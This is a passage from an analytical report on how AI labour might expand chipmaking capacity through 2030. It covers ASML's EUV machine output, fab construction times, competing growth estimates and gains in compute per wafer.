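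ASML's newest machine, High-NA, prints finer features and could replace several EUV exposures with one. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung plans to use it for memory production in 2028, but TSMC plans to wait until 2030 or 2031. High-NA will probably have little effect on AI processors before then.

### Gains on machines already installed

ASML sells upgrades that make existing machines faster, which fabs can install sooner than they can get new machines. Its service and upgrade business brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about €400 million more than it had forecast, which Tom's Hardware attributes largely to demand for these upgrades. The NXE:3800F is 13% faster than its predecessor. If upgrades made half of the installed machines faster by the same amount, the fleet's capacity would rise by 6.5%.

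AI labour could also recover lost machine time. Cutting losses by 30%, as assumed earlier for a leading fab, would add about 7% to the number of useful exposures, not counting any gain in yield. Together with the upgrades, the increase would be about 14%.

Larger gains would need a different process. A more sensitive photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, needs a smaller dose of light. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* attributes much of the past and expected rise in EUV throughput to new resists and stronger light sources. In the rough model above, cutting the dose from three times the rated level to two times would raise throughput by 37%. But fewer photons would strike each feature, so random variation could spoil more of them. AI researchers could suggest new resists and estimate their defect rates, but a fab would have to test them on real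 wafers, with the delays described earlier.

If chipmakers achieved the 14%, the smaller dose and the cut from 20 passes to 15, the installed machines could support about 1.8 times as many gigawatts, equivalent to adding roughly 560 machines to a fleet of 700. No one has shown that all three are possible at once. Lower doses may conflict with using fewer passes, because with fewer passes a single exposure has to print finer detail.

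The 1,000-watt source will probably come too late to matter in 2030. If AI researchers could bring it forward by two years, and if half the machines in use could be upgraded to it, capacity would rise by 21–35%, depending on the dose. Speeding up its development may be one of the most valuable problems in chipmaking for AI to work on.

### ASML's output and plans

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025. In its second-quarter 2026 results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for that year at around 65 machines, planned to add 30% for 2027 and said it was looking into another 30% for 2028. Those increases would raise capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter, an annual rate of 68.

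By October ASML's Fouquet had told analysts that the two increases of 30% "will not allow us to meet our customer demand", according to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that ASML is now considering perhaps a dozen more machines in 2028.

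| Year | Patel, March 2026 | ASML, April 2026 | ASML, July 2026 | ASML, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | At least 60 | About 65 | About 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | At least 80 | About 85 | About 85 |
| 2028 | – | – | About 110, if approved | Perhaps 120 |
| 2030 | About 100 | – | – | – |

ASML therefore hopes its 2028 output will exceed what Patel thought possible only by the end of the decade, and only with very aggressive expansion. This has a limited effect on the ceiling, because new machines add to a large existing stock and the extra ones arrive late in the period. If ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028 to 2030, the world will have about 755 at the end of 2030 instead of 705, an increase of 7%. Even if it makes 122 in 2028 and then increases output by 30% a year, the total will be about 910.

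### Why the machines are hard to make

Patel divides an EUV machine into four main parts: the light source, the optics, the stage that carries the mask and the stage that carries the wafer. The light source has to hit each falling droplet of tin with three laser pulses. The first two spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third heats it enough to give off EUV light.

Zeiss's optics are mirrors with many extremely thin layers, and a small flaw in the layers or the curvature can ruin the image. Patel thinks each machine has about 18 of them, so Zeiss would make around 1,200 a year for 65 machines and around 2,000 for 110. These are small numbers for a factory, so much of the work still resembles a craft, and new specialists take a long time to train.

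The two stages move in opposite directions as the machine scans each field, accelerating at about nine times gravity, as Patel recalls. One layer of the chip must still line up with the next to within about 3 nm. Errors from different parts add up, so most parts have to be accurate to less than a nanometre. ASML therefore has to test the machine as a whole before shipping and again after reassembly.

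Patel and ASML disagree about which part of this chain is holding back output. Patel says Zeiss and other suppliers have not tried to expand much. According to the Khaleej Times, Fouquet said in October that ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limit. He has a reason to reassure investors, but both could be right. Zeiss may be able to supply mirrors for 120 machines a year, but not for anywhere near the couple of hundred that Patel thinks AI companies need.

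Assembly seems to be the immediate problem, since one of ASML's main remedies is to shorten assembly times. If the number of assembly bays limits output, ASML can build 25% more machines by spending 20% less time on each.

### Physical limits or caution?

EUV machines cost far less than the data centres they make possible. By Patel's figures, the 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt a year cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion. He assumes a price of $300–400 million per machine. ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026 work out at about $270 million per machine, which would put the cost of 3.5 machines below $1 billion.

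Even this comparison understates the difference, because a machine lasts for years. Over ten years, the same 3.5 machines would make the chips for ten gigawatts, or $500 billion of data centres at today's cost. Doubling the price of the machines would add only about 0.25% to the cost of each data centre. AI companies could easily afford to pay ASML to expand faster, so price cannot be what limits the number of machines.

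But ASML receives only a small part of the value, and it would be left with an empty factory if demand fell. Patel argues that each level of the supply chain builds a little less than its customers ask for because suppliers doubt the forecasts of AI demand. If each of three levels builds 10% less than the level above requests, the lowest builds only 73% of what the AI companies wanted.

At its 2022 investor day, ASML aimed for enough capacity to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025. SemiAnalysis, Patel's own research firm, doubted both that ASML could ship so many and that customers would want them. ASML shipped fewer than half that number in 2025. Its managers evidently thought they could reach roughly today's planned output years earlier, although a target is weaker evidence of what ASML can make than a working production line.

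The 2026 plans also point to caution. ASML told analysts in July that it could make both increases of 30% by using its existing buildings better, without new cleanrooms, according to StatementDog's summary of the transcript. If there was room to build about 110 machines a year, floor space did not limit ASML to 44 in 2025. Suppliers might still have needed time to expand, though, and some of the improvements in assembly may be new.

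Buildings do become a limit after 2028. ASML began work on a second campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), and the Khaleej Times reports that the first phase will not open before 2029. The Korea Times reports that orders for chipmaking equipment also typically take 18 months to two years to fill, so an order placed in late 2026 would usually arrive in mid-2028 or later.

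Caution and physical limits cannot be cleanly separated, because past caution causes physical limits later. If ASML had started its new campus in 2023, it might have opened in 2026. However confident ASML is in late 2026, it cannot open the campus before 2029. The plans for 2027 and 2028 mostly reflect earlier doubts, while the plans for 2030 still depend partly on what ASML and its suppliers decide now.

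They have some reason to hesitate. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies told the Khaleej Times that investors were sceptical about the very high expectations for 2028 and 2029. ASML now asks customers for down payments that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, calls "enough to hurt" if they cancel. It is also holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030 while it checks that customers will be ready and that it can deliver. More down payments would be good evidence that the supply chain had started to expand for AI, especially if ASML passed some of the money on to its suppliers.

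### What AI labour could do at ASML

Cognitive AI could help most where ASML and its suppliers are short of experts. It could diagnose why a new machine misses its alignment target, plan tests, check suppliers' parts against measurements and guide less experienced technicians through assembly. It could also look for design changes that remove steps or make a difficult part easier to produce. ASML (2025) has partnered with the French company Mistral AI to put AI into its products, mainly to improve the machines' performance and customers' yield.

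Robots could eventually do some of the assembly, but they would have to handle small batches of very different parts with great precision. Mirrors would still need time in polishing, coating and measuring machines, and laser sources would still need long tests. Cognitive AI can use that equipment more efficiently, but once the equipment is running at full capacity, a supplier has to buy more.

Suppose AI labour raises ASML's output by 25%, from 110 machines a year to about 137 in both 2028 and 2029. That adds 55 machines to the roughly 645 that would otherwise run throughout 2030, raising the ceiling on compute by 8.5%. A 25% rise in throughput on every installed machine would raise the ceiling by 25%. So until about 2030, AI engineers would probably add more compute by improving the machines already in fabs than by helping ASML build more. After 2030 this could reverse, because gains on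 installed machines run out and a larger machine industry keeps adding to the stock.

### How to use the ceiling

The ceiling is the most compute the industry could make in a year, not a forecast of how much it will make. The total stock of compute can grow larger than this. If the industry made 200 gigawatts a year and chips lasted five years, the stock would level off at 1,000 gigawatts.

Counting only the machines that run throughout 2030 makes the estimate more realistic. Under ASML's present plans, there would be about 645. They could support 191 gigawatts a year at Patel's 75 wafers an hour, or 249 gigawatts at the 98 wafers an hour estimated for newer machines. If AI uses between half and three-quarters of these machines, the range is about 95–190 gigawatts a year. More EUV passes on each memory wafer would lower this range, while new resists or better processes would raise it.

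Even the bottom of the range is several times the 20 gigawatts that Patel expects America to add in 2026. EUV machines therefore leave a lot of room for AI chip production to grow, though much of that growth would take capacity from other products. Once AI has most of the capacity, the gigawatts made each year can grow only through more machines or more output from each one. With 755 machines in use and 110 more arriving each year, the added machines alone would raise production by about 15% a year, and that rate would fall as the stock grew.

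The calculation also assumes that there are enough fabs to house all the machines. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts would take 11 million 3 nm wafers a year, or more than 900,000 a month, along with 34 million memory wafers a year. Patel's interviewer suggested, without claiming to know, that the world's 3 nm capacity was about 150,000 wafers a month. If that is roughly right, 3 nm capacity would have to grow about sixfold. A shortage of memory or cleanrooms could easily stop the industry from reaching the EUV limit.

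The limit could also be too low, because it assumes Rubin chips and today's manufacturing methods. Chipmakers could add some capacity on older nodes that do not need EUV. Better chips could also do more useful computing with the same power and the same number of wafers, which would increase compute without raising the limit in gigawatts.

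## Estimating how fast AI could add fabs and machines

For EUV machines to support 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030, chipmakers would need fab space for them, and 3 nm capacity would have to grow perhaps sixfold. AI labour could speed up this expansion, but only in steps limited by skilled work. Other steps depend on machines with long lead times or on waiting for physical processes to finish.

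### From permit to full output

On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to high volume. A fab started in early 2027 would reach high volume between early 2030 and early 2032. For a new node, TSMC estimates that the whole process, from developing the technology to ramping it up, takes five to seven years.

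McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* puts the time from the start of construction to volume production at 28–32 months in East Asia, 40–50 in Europe and more than 50 for some American fabs. The table below gives an illustrative split of these totals into steps. The three steps after design and permits add up to 30 months in Taiwan and 50 in the United States, in line with McKinsey's figures.

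| Step (months) | Taiwan | US | US with cognitive AI | US with robots too | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | Engineers, lawyers and officials |
| Building and cleanroom | 14 | 28 | 25 | 14 | Construction labour |
| Machine installation | 10 | 14 | 12 | 10 | Machine deliveries and specialist labour |
| Process qualification | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | The time wafers spend in the fab |
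| Total to volume production | 36 | 62 | 50 | 36 | |

The two AI columns assume that cognitive AI halves the time needed for design and permits and cuts the time for each of the remaining steps by 10–15%. Robots working around the clock then bring American builders up to Taiwan's current speed.

Cognitive AI could draft permit applications and environmental studies in days, but officials would still have to approve them. *No Permits No Fabs*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, quotes a 2017 White House report that called American permitting "slow, unpredictable, and lacking in transparency". AI could shorten government reviews only if agencies used it too and the law let them decide sooner.

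Installing a fab's machines takes a lot of skilled manual work. A typical large fab has a 40,000 m² cleanroom and 2,000 machines, according to figures from the engineering company Exyte reported in Semiconductor Digest. Each machine needs an average of 50 connections to power, gases, chemicals and other services, or about 100,000 in all. AI could plan the order of the work and check it, but without robots, people would still have to make the connections by hand.

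During qualification, engineers run test wafers until the new fab's chips meet their specifications. An advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to make, so one full pass takes most of the six months in the table. Extra engineers could run more tests in parallel, but the first wafers wouldn't finish any sooner.

Chipmaking machines typically arrive 18 months to two years after a chipmaker orders them. In the Taiwanese schedule, the building is ready for them 14 months after construction starts, so the chipmaker has to order them four to ten months before breaking ground. If robots could put up the building in seven months, the chipmaker would have to order them 11 to 17 months before breaking ground. A company that waited for the building permit before ordering would have an empty cleanroom for most of a year or longer.

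A fab can take more than a year to start volume production after construction ends. TSMC reported in April 2026 that it had finished building its second fab in Arizona. Volume production there is due to start more than 14 months later, in the third quarter of 2027, according to *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* by the Taiwanese news site NOWnews (2026). Output then grows gradually. TSMC's 2 nm process entered volume production in late 2025, but it brought in only 3% of the company's sales in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to Focus Taiwan.

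Chipmakers can shorten the wait by preparing sites before they are sure of needing them. The extra Tainan fab that TSMC announced in October 2026 is due to reach volume production only 15 to 20 months later, so TSMC presumably already had the land and had partly prepared it. TSMC is also closing two old fabs that use smaller wafers and using the space to support its advanced processes.

### Why American fabs take longer

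Exyte measures construction time only until a fab starts processing wafers, so its figures are lower than McKinsey's. It estimates about 20 months for a very large fab in Taiwan, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction.

High wages and inexperienced workers add to the cost of building fabs in the United States. McKinsey says an hour of fab construction labour costs four or five times as much there as in Asia. Many of the workers are new to the job because the country had built few fabs for decades. Machines cost about the same everywhere, so cheap robot labour would mostly reduce the cost of the building and of connecting the machines.

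TSMC's first Arizona fab took nearly five years because of labour problems, rising costs and cultural barriers, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. The article cites a Nikkei report that TSMC plans to build later fabs in about two years, now that it knows the local contractors and obstacles, though TSMC had not confirmed this. But 聯合新聞網 reports that the third Arizona fab could contribute from 2028, earlier than planned. If people can save that much time by learning from one project, AI that had studied every previous project might help a first-time builder avoid many of the same mistakes.

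However, building each fab faster only temporarily increases the number finished each year. Suppose a chipmaker starts five fabs a year and each takes three years, so it has 15 under construction. If AI cuts the time to two years, the company finishes five extra fabs as the number under construction falls to 10, and then returns to finishing five a year. To keep finishing more, it has to start more fabs each year and have machines to put in them.

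### What new capacity costs

*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs about $16 billion at 5 nm and $28–30 billion at 2 nm. The cost at 3 nm is presumably in between. A gigawatt of Rubin needs 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, or about 4,600 a month for a year, so the fab capacity to make one gigawatt a year costs roughly $1.5–2.8 billion. That is small compared with the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of data centre, especially since the fab can supply another gigawatt the next year.

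Raising 3 nm capacity from about 150,000 to 920,000 wafers a month, enough for 200 gigawatts a year, would cost around $250–460 billion, not including memory fabs. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on all its fabs and equipment in 2026. At that rate, the 3 nm expansion alone would take four to seven and a half years.

In the last major transition, chipmakers could reuse 60–70% of their equipment when converting old capacity to the new node, but Bajarin says this share is collapsing at the newest nodes because the transistors and power connections are so different. AI engineers might find ways to reuse more of the old machines. Otherwise, moving to better chips uses up new machines that could have increased wafer output.

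### TSMC's plans in late 2026

TSMC is already expanding much faster than it used to. It spent $40.9 billion in 2025, according to Longport, and the midpoint of its 2026 budget is about 52% higher. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion.

Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* says that TSMC is building and equipping around 20 fabs at once, rather than the usual four or five. TSMC plans 13 in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, though some of those in Taiwan are for packaging. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, but gave no firm schedule.

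TSMC said in July that it expected no bottlenecks to its plans because it works with equipment suppliers well in advance, but ASML said in October that even its planned increases would not satisfy its customers. Both statements could be true if TSMC reserved its machines early and its rivals have to wait. In that case, TSMC's plans would be a poor guide to how fast the whole industry can grow.

The number of EUV machines is a better measure. The world had 250–300 at the start of 2026, and ASML planned to make about 65 that year, so the fleet was growing by about 24% a year before AI labour had much effect. Advanced wafer output may grow more slowly, because new nodes and memory chips need more EUV passes per wafer.

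### A Samsung engineer's estimate

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States has estimated how much AI labour could speed up growth in fab capacity. The industry association SEMI forecasts that capacity at 7 nm and below will grow by 14% a year. The engineer thinks AI that did all office work at ten times human speed would raise that growth rate by 20–30%, to between 16.8% and 18.2% a year, even if capable humanoid robots were also available.

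If capacity grew 14% a year, it would be 1.93 times today's after five years. With AI, it would be 2.17 to 2.31 times today's, or 13–20% more than without it. It would also double in 4.1 to 4.5 years instead of 5.3.

The engineer expects little from robots because advanced fabs already move wafers automatically and people mainly do repairs. Companies can train entry-level technicians in a couple of months and fully qualified ones in two years, so better teaching could relieve a shortage sooner than building millions of robots. Robots would also need months of testing, since one that confused two similar seals could ruin a great deal of production. These are good reasons for doubt in a running fab, but they matter less on a construction site, where most of the work is manual and mistakes usually cost less.

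The engineer admits that the 20–30% is a guess. The write-up also gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a year in one place and about 65 a quarter in another. The yearly figure is correct. The error does not affect the result, because the engineer did not calculate the growth rate from the number of machines. But without such a calculation, the engineer gives no reason why the uplift should be 20–30% rather than 10% or 60%.

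The estimate seems low for the first few years. By the engineer's figures, AI would add 5–7% to capacity after two years, whereas better labour might add 10–25% to output at a leading fab with its present machines. The 14% baseline also looks out of date. If advanced capacity grew as fast as the EUV fleet, at 24% a year, the same uplift would raise growth to 29–31%. Capacity after five years would be 3.5 to 3.9 times today's, compared with 2.9 times without the uplift.

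### The case for a tenfold increase

A far more optimistic estimate comes from Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They consider the whole physical economy and ask what would happen if AI directed human workers. Workers could wear cameras and microphones, and AI could watch what they do, advise them in real time and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

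- Workers would produce about twice as much each, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times the average.
- Better-run organisations would produce about three times as much, because the best firms are about three times as productive as the average one.
- The number of manual workers would roughly double as AI took over office jobs and people moved to physical work.

The product is 12, which they round to about ten. They give no date, saying only that AI could in principle spread this way quite quickly, depending on regulation and how well people adapt.

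Robots would then take over the physical work and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the robots could multiply from American manufacturing, which takes about two years to add as much value as its buildings and machines are worth. They think AI management could make those buildings and machines two to four times as productive, so the number of robots might double in about a year. In their appendix, they conclude more cautiously that the first doublings would take "on the order of a few years".

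Applying this method to TSMC shows why it does not work for a single industry. In 2025 TSMC added about NT$3,010 billion of value with property, plant and equipment worth NT$3,460 billion, which implies its physical capital could double in about 14 months. But TSMC has to buy its EUV machines with the money it earns from chips, and it can buy only as many as ASML and its suppliers can make. High chip profits also shorten the calculated doubling time without speeding up ASML's production.

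### Which gains apply to chipmaking?

The three gains apply very differently to running fabs, building them and making the machines.

| Gain | Running a leading fab | Building fabs | Making machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× output per worker | Small, because machines limit output | Large where crews lack experience | Useful in assembly and testing |
| 3× from better-run firms | Mostly achieved already | Up to about 2× in the United States | Some, through faster assembly and fewer defects |
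| 2× as many workers | Very small | Large, especially for night shifts | Slow, because specialists need long training |

In a running fab, Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain almost disappears. With a capital share of 0.8 and σ of 0.5, 12 times as much labour would raise output by only 22%. Well-run firms also outperform badly run ones in chipmaking, but TSMC is already at the top.

Construction fits their argument better. According to Exyte's figures, Taiwanese builders are 1.9 times as fast as American ones, and TSMC's reported two-year target for Arizona is 2.5 times as fast as its first attempt there. These ratios are close to the gain they expect from better-run organisations. AI could therefore speed up an inexperienced builder a lot, but improve much less on Taiwan's present speed.

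Toolmakers are in between. People do much of the assembly, so AI guidance and extra shifts could raise output, but only until the assembly bays and testing equipment are full. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge in general terms that one type of physical capital could hold back the growth of everything else if it improves slowly and has no good substitute. EUV machines are an obvious candidate.

Robots could help most with repetitive, high-volume work, such as laying pipes and preparing cleanroom panels, and least with the handful of delicate parts in each EUV machine. A robot would get few chances to practise at a firm that makes only 65 or 85 machines a year, though AI could make up for some of this by practising in simulation.

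### Other industries that grew quickly

Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars are useful checks because demand for them grew quickly. Davidson and Hadshar report that the number of each doubled about every two years, and that companies have built ambitious factories in less than a year when they made a serious effort. By contrast, the most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

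ASML's plans are close to the two-year doubling pace. It shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans capacity for about 85 in 2027, mostly with human labour. 2025 was an unusually low year, which makes this growth easier, and a plan is weaker evidence than finished machines. Still, ASML's plans are a reason not to rule out that production of complicated machines could grow as fast as production of consumer goods.

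None of these cases supports yearly doubling, though. Production of solar panels and phones is also easier to expand than production of EUV machines, because many companies can make panels and phones, and their suppliers can specialise in large volumes. AI computing capacity has grown faster, at about 2.5 times a year, but part of that growth came from better chips and from fab capacity taken from phones, so it does not show that the industry can double its fabs every year.

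### What the two estimates disagree about

The Samsung engineer mainly considers the next two or three years, while Davidson and Hadshar describe what could follow once robots can build factories and machines. The table below shows how much this difference in time horizon matters. The first two rows use the engineer's growth rates for wafer capacity. The other rows show the number of EUV machines, starting with 100 in use and 24 new ones in the first year. They leave out retirements and the months needed to install each machine.

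| Assumption | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity grows 14% a year | 1.3× | 1.9× | 3.7× |
| Capacity grows 18.2% a year | 1.4× | 2.3× | 5.3× |
| Machine production grows 30% a year | 1.6× | 3.2× | 11× |
| Machine production grows 30% a year, then doubles yearly from year six | 1.6× | 3.2× | 46× |
| Machine production grows 30% in year two, then doubles yearly | 1.6× | 5.9× | 161× |

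After two years the estimates are close, and most of the difference comes from the baseline rather than from AI. After ten years the highest estimate is about 30 times the engineer's upper figure. That row is not a forecast, because electric power, materials or a lack of customers would probably slow growth long before it reached 161 times today's capacity. In the last two rows, delaying the start of yearly doubling by three years cuts the number of machines after ten years by nearly three-quarters. A long-range forecast therefore depends mainly on when, if ever, toolmakers and their suppliers can start doubling their output quickly.

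The estimates also assume different levels of demand. SEMI's 14% forecast reflects what chipmakers expected to sell and were willing to build, while Davidson and Hadshar assume that governments and companies would have huge incentives to expand. TSMC's behaviour supports parts of both views. It raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion within six months as demand grew, which suggests that some of the usual slowness is a choice. But Wei told analysts in July that "all the truth together is not a truth", meaning that he believes each customer is honest but still discounts what they ask for.

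Money does not seem to limit TSMC's expansion. It had $110 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, nearly twice its annual budget for new capacity. If AI labour made compute much more valuable, customers could also pay larger deposits, which would make it safer for TSMC to build early, though it would still have to wait for the machines.

The hardest disagreement to settle is about who would build the fabs and machines. The engineer assumes AI and robots would fill jobs at today's companies. Davidson and Hadshar imagine networks of factories making parts for machines that make other machines. For chipmaking, this would mean copying or replacing ASML and its thousands of suppliers. AI could in principle work on all of those suppliers' problems at once, but it would first need their unwritten knowledge or enough equipment to rediscover it by experiment.

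Terafab, a chip factory project by Elon Musk's companies, is an early test of how easily a newcomer can do this. When asked about it in April, Wei said there were "no shortcuts" in building and ramping up a fab. By October, TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, but 华尔街见闻 reports that Wei insisted TSMC must run any such fab. If the talks succeed, they will show that a newcomer can provide a building and money, but not that it can develop a leading process without TSMC. It would be much stronger evidence for rapid rebuilding if Terafab made advanced chips in volume on its own within three years.

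If AI helped ASML build 25% more machines in 2028 and 2029, the industry's output in 2030 would be 8.5% higher. Combined with the 10–25% gain on existing machines, this would raise output by about 19–36% over what the industry would otherwise make. A larger gain would require toolmakers to expand sooner than they now plan. Early signs would include delivery times for new machines falling well below 18 months, robots connecting machines at fab sites, and a second supplier qualifying to make EUV mirrors.

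## Estimating the gain in compute per wafer

If fabs stopped increasing their wafer output, compute output would still grow, because newer chips do more calculations with the same area of silicon. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics processors, the family that includes most AI accelerators. If power per wafer stayed constant, that trend alone would raise the compute from a fixed supply of wafers by about 29% a year.

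AI labour could add to this growth in four ways, listed from shortest delay to longest: moving wafers from phones and PCs to AI, designing better chips for existing processes, improving the processes and developing new kinds of hardware.

### Moving wafers from phones and PCs

This route gives AI more of a node's wafers without changing what each one can do, so the share AI already uses limits the gain. If AI uses half the wafers, getting the rest can at most double its compute from that node.

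Much of the move to AI chips has already happened at 3 nm. Apple used most of this capacity in 2025, but Nvidia will use about 70% of it by 2027, according to Patel's figures. If Nvidia took all the rest, its output would rise by a factor of 1.4. The gain for AI as a whole would be smaller, because Google's and Amazon's AI chips already use some of the remaining 30%.

AI chips could gain more capacity at 2 nm. Patel expects Apple to use most of the 2 nm capacity in 2026, nearly half in 2027, and a much smaller share after that. Outbidding Apple today wouldn't be enough for AI companies to use this capacity, because most of their 2 nm designs are more than a year from production. AI labour could help by adapting designs to a new node faster. If it halved an 18-month redesign, AI chips could use the capacity nine months sooner.

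For memory, suppose AI uses 30% of DRAM wafers and phones and PCs use 45%. If a third of the phone and PC wafers went to AI instead, AI would have 45%, or 1.5 times as many as before. But chipmakers can't use spare logic capacity to relieve a memory shortage, because converting a logic fab to DRAM takes a long time.

Some of the barriers are commercial. Patel says TSMC would rather give capacity to Amazon's ordinary server processor than to Amazon's AI chip, because it expects steadier demand for the server processor. Robots also need efficient, leading-edge chips, so they could take wafers away from data centres.

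Reallocating wafers from other chips to AI chips is a one-off gain, because it can't continue once AI has most of the wafers. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how quickly AI might transform the economy, Tom Davidson suspected that AI chips had been growing by about 30% a year mainly by displacing other chips. A forecast that AI will use 50–75% of EUV capacity in 2030 already includes this gain, so adding it again would double-count it.

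### Better designs on the same process

Ho and colleagues' figures for the H100 give a rough idea of how many transistors a better design could save. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second and can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it has about 148,000 transistors for each operation it performs per cycle. Ho and colleagues assume that at least a third of these, or about 49,000, serve 16-bit arithmetic. A bare 16-bit multiplier might need only 4,800, so the H100 uses roughly ten times the theoretical minimum for this arithmetic.

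Designers can't remove all of that overhead, because some of the extra transistors control the calculation or make the chip faster and more reliable. A more specialised chip needs fewer of them but can do fewer kinds of work, which is risky if AI models change before the chip is obsolete.

Keeping data close to where the chip uses it also saves energy and time, and can matter more than faster arithmetic. In Ho and colleagues' table of energy use, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while sending a single bit off the chip takes 1 to 10. Suppose one step of running a model takes 1 millisecond of calculation and 4 of communication. Tripling the speed of calculation makes the whole step only 15% faster, but making communication ten times as fast makes the step 3.6 times as fast.

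Nvidia's move from Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, to Blackwell suggests how large such gains can be. Patel says Blackwell performs about 20 times as well when running two large Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, at 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. Both generations use essentially the same manufacturing process. Blackwell has two large dies where Hopper has one, so if Patel's figure is per accelerator, the gain per logic wafer is about 10 times. Blackwell also uses more memory, so the gain per memory wafer differs from both figures.

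This is Patel's own figure for one kind of work, and other work may gain much less. The computer scientist Charles Leiserson and colleagues warned in 2020 that gains from software, algorithms and chip architecture would be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", according to *Everything Old is New Again*, an essay on how to organise semiconductor research. They also expected returns to diminish as engineers explored each type of calculation more fully.

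A design can also use less of whichever part is scarce. Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM, which stores about four times as many bits per wafer. But an HBM stack in Rubin transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second along 11–13 mm of the chip's edge, while ordinary DRAM would transfer 0.06 to 0.13 along the same edge, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. AI designers might find a useful compromise for slow background work, though the interviewee doubts that many customers would accept slower answers.

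AI could do most of the design work, including comparing layouts, writing the circuit description and checking for errors. The company would still have to make masks, print the first chips and test them. Suppose design takes 12 months, the first chips take six and a corrected version takes another six. If AI cuts the design time to three months, the total falls from 24 months to 15. Better checking would save another six months if it made the corrected version unnecessary.

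A measured gain in compute per wafer from the finished chip would be much stronger evidence than a speedup in part of the design work. A good test would have two teams design the same kind of chip for the same process, one with AI and one without, and compare useful work per wafer. The Hopper–Blackwell comparison doesn't isolate AI's contribution, but it does make a further gain of two to five times from design seem plausible over several years. Designers would get the lower figure by removing half of the H100's overhead, though newer chips have probably removed some of it already.

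### Could 7 nm fabs help?

If better designs can do so much, AI companies might not need the newest fabs. The interviewer asked Patel why chipmakers couldn't go back to making 7 nm chips, which don't require EUV machines. Nvidia's 7 nm A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and he put the Blackwell B100 at a little over 1,000 trillion, which is only about three times as many at the same numerical precision.

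The comparison favours older fabs even more per wafer, because the B100 has two large dies and the A100 has one. The interviewer's figures therefore imply a gain of only 1.6 times per die. Patel gave a range of 1,000 to 2,000 trillion for Blackwell, which would make the gain 1.6 to 3.2 times.

Patel replied that peak arithmetic is a poor measure because Nvidia optimised the chips for different number formats, the A100 for 16-bit, Hopper for 8-bit and Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit. Large models also run across many chips, and DeepSeek, for example, had spread its model over 160. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between nearby chips and about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. A smaller node fits more computing into each chip, so less data has to cross the slow links.

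He used the 20-fold gap between Hopper and Blackwell to show how much this matters. But the two chips share a process, so the gap is evidence for the value of design and networking, and only weak evidence of the disadvantage of using an older node. The interviewer can argue that engineers could bring many of the same improvements to a new 7 nm chip. Huawei has already improved its older-node Ascend accelerators by putting two dies in one package.

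Patel has a good answer to this too. Almost any packaging improvement that works at 7 nm also works at 3 nm, so the newer node keeps its advantage. He also says that some of Rubin's features would be impossible on 7 nm, even in a completely new design. To settle the argument, someone would have to design the best possible AI chip for each node and compare them on the same models.

The following table shows how much compute is at stake. The interviewer guessed that the world can make about 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, or 1.8 million a year. At 3 nm, that many wafers would be enough for about 33 gigawatts of Rubin chips, based on Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt.

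| Basis for comparing the nodes | 3 nm advantage per wafer | Value of all the 7 nm wafers, in gigawatts of Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer's guess | 2× | 16 a year |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic per die, A100 and Rubin | 8× | 4 a year |
| Whole Hopper–Blackwell gap, wrongly applied to the node | 20× | 1.6 a year |

The second row uses Patel's figure of about 5,000 trillion operations a second for Rubin, which also has two dies. A new 7 nm design should do better than the A100, so the true value is probably between 4 and 16 gigawatts a year. The interviewer's suggestion of another 50 or 100 gigawatts seems too high unless it includes the power that less efficient chips would draw.

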